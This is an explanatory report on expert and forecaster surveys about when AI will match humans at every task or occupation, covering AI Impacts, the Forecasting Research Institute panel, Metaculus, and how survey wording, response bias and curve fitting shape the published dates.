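Survey respondents also estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* compares these dates with those for high-level machine intelligence in surveys up to 2023.

| Survey | Researchers | 50 per cent chance for every task | 50 per cent chance for every occupation |
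|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better could also do every occupation, and the dates in the last column should be no later than those in the column before it. They are 56 to 104 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious, since respondents answer questions about truck drivers and surgeons before the question about all occupations.

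Both questions also set a much higher standard than human-level AI, because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could automate 90 per cent of these tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that it could automate 99 per cent of them within 50 years, so raising the share from 90 to 99 per cent doubled the forecast time.

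### What the dates assume

In the question about tasks, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their dates therefore leave out what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as nuclear wars and pandemics. They probably leave out a ban on AI research too, although it's unclear whether a deliberate ban counts as a disruption.

Allowing for catastrophes makes little difference to the forecast. The yearly risk implied by the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gives about a 7 per cent chance of a catastrophe between 2023 and 2047. Even if every catastrophe ended AI research, the 50 per cent chance by 2047 would fall only to about 47 per cent.

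A ban could make a much larger difference, but AI researchers are divided about whether to slow down. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34 per cent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

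The AI Impacts survey's statistics also assume that machines will eventually surpass people. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to them, a smooth curve that always climbs towards 100 per cent. Suppose a researcher gives machines a 10 per cent chance within 10 years, 15 per cent within 20 and 20 per cent within 40, because she thinks they will probably never manage it. The curve fitted to her answers will still imply that they are certain to succeed eventually. When people wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. This hardly affects the date for a 50 per cent chance, but it means the published curves can't show how likely researchers think it is that machines will never surpass people.

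### How many people say "never"

A few smaller surveys did let people say that it would never happen.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Answered "never" or "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, mostly AI researchers | The year when there is a 50 per cent chance of a machine that does most professions as well as a typical human | 4.1% |
| The same | The same | The year when there is a 90 per cent chance | 16.5% |
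| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | When superintelligence will arrive | 25% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Whether and when AI will match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | 3.9% |

Vincent Müller and Bostrom's survey is the most useful of these, because it separates people who think machines will probably never match humans from those who think it likely but not certain. Only 7 of the 170 respondents thought the chance of this would never reach 50 per cent, but 28 thought it would never reach 90 per cent. They gave these answers even though Müller and Bostrom, like AI Impacts, asked them to assume that science continues undisturbed.

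The computer scientist Oren Etzioni got the highest share, but he asked about superintelligence, and in 2016, long before today's language models. The Cybernews poll is recent, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent of the poll's respondents thought general AI already existed. But the poll's 3.9 per cent is only four of 103 people. Even if the 103 were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent.

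Researchers who expect machines to reach the human level don't assume that superintelligence will follow. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some respondents were asked to suppose that machines could already do every task better than people. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years later, and 60 per cent after 30 years. The first figure has not changed since 2016, and the second has risen by only 10 percentage points.

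### What forecasting panels expect

A low share of "never" answers would not show that people think the outcome is inevitable, because someone who names a year may still have serious doubts. It is better to ask for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2026 with a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters. Its definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

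- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90 per cent of their colleagues, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

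News reports tend to quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the probability for each date by the 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The experts' overall estimate therefore reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

The other 20 per cent covers everything that could prevent agreement before 2100, including a ban, a collapse, slow progress and continued dispute over whether a machine counts as AGI. The median expert's chance of "never" is therefore at most 20 per cent, provided that the panel would recognise AGI if it existed. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the institute previously corrected a report on a similar question after critics noticed that it had presented forecasts of what panelists would say as forecasts of what would happen.

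Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gives much earlier dates. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The general system has to pass a long written conversation test and control a robot that assembles a model car, but it doesn't have to outperform professionals in every desk job. This difference in definition probably explains part of the gap between 2032 and 2050. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, so AI enthusiasts may be over-represented.

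### Whether present methods are enough

Many researchers think AI will need new methods to match human intelligence. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 475 AAAI members, 76 per cent of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 per cent said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough and 26.2 per cent thought they might be.

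The Cybernews respondents who gave these answers overwhelmingly thought AGI was possible, though the answers are sometimes quoted as if most experts thought it was impossible. Two thirds of the respondents said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least some must expect the breakthrough soon. The doubts about scaling are a reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a trend in computing power.

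### What philosophers think about the mind

Philosophers disagree more about the mind than AI researchers do about whether AGI is possible. In David Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, 52 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards physicalism, and 32 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. Only interactionist dualists have a reason to expect machines to fall short of human intelligence, and they presumably make up much less than 32 per cent of philosophers. About 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious.

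The American public is more doubtful than AI researchers that machines will ever have experiences. In 2024 Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans how likely it was that no AI system would ever have experiences. The median answer was 10 per cent among researchers and 25 per cent among the public.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023 AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance by 2040, and the second group's by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the result also depends on how analysts fit each person's curve and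 combine the curves.

Some differences in how surveys define human-level AI have had little effect on forecasts, though they should matter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed 296 researchers about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks, an easier standard than doing every task. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that such machines would exist by 2060, almost the same date as in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. Respondents may have a rough date for "human-level AI" in mind and give it regardless of the exact definition.

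### Who answers

The share of researchers who answer the AI Impacts survey fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2024. In 2023 the organisers offered $50 and described the subject vaguely, to avoid hearing only from people with strong views about AI. They checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents and found nothing that would change the results much.

Other surveys have had clearer problems. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the 100 most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI and were the most likely to reply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and with more certainty than people at two general AI conferences.

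The AI Impacts surveys probably have the opposite problem. They recruit published researchers, and the leading AI companies publish much less than they used to, so the surveys under-represent the people who have seen the newest models. Those people also have a financial interest in the technology.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions, because this treats them as having special access to the future. In 2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers for their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3 per cent named a threat to human existence, while 5 per cent named hype. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. That conclusion goes too far, because a researcher can expect superintelligence and still worry more about criminals using AI next year.

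### How past forecasts have turned out

Good and Yudkowsky expected machines to overtake people too soon, but respondents to recent surveys have mostly expected advances too late. In 2023 researchers thought it would take 27 years before AI had a 50 per cent chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge released his proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. He guided Claude, so it may not strictly count, but few of the 2023 respondents can have expected anything close to it so soon.

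The 2026 panel was also too cautious. It forecast the length of the longest task that any AI system would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the public by 2037. If the task length doubles every four to seven months, it will go from three hours to eight in less than a year.

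*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted for six months ahead typically took 6 to 18 months. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though he also rates his own forecasts as too slow.

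Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so the results don't favor the earlier forecasts over the later ones. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will be able to do everything that people can.
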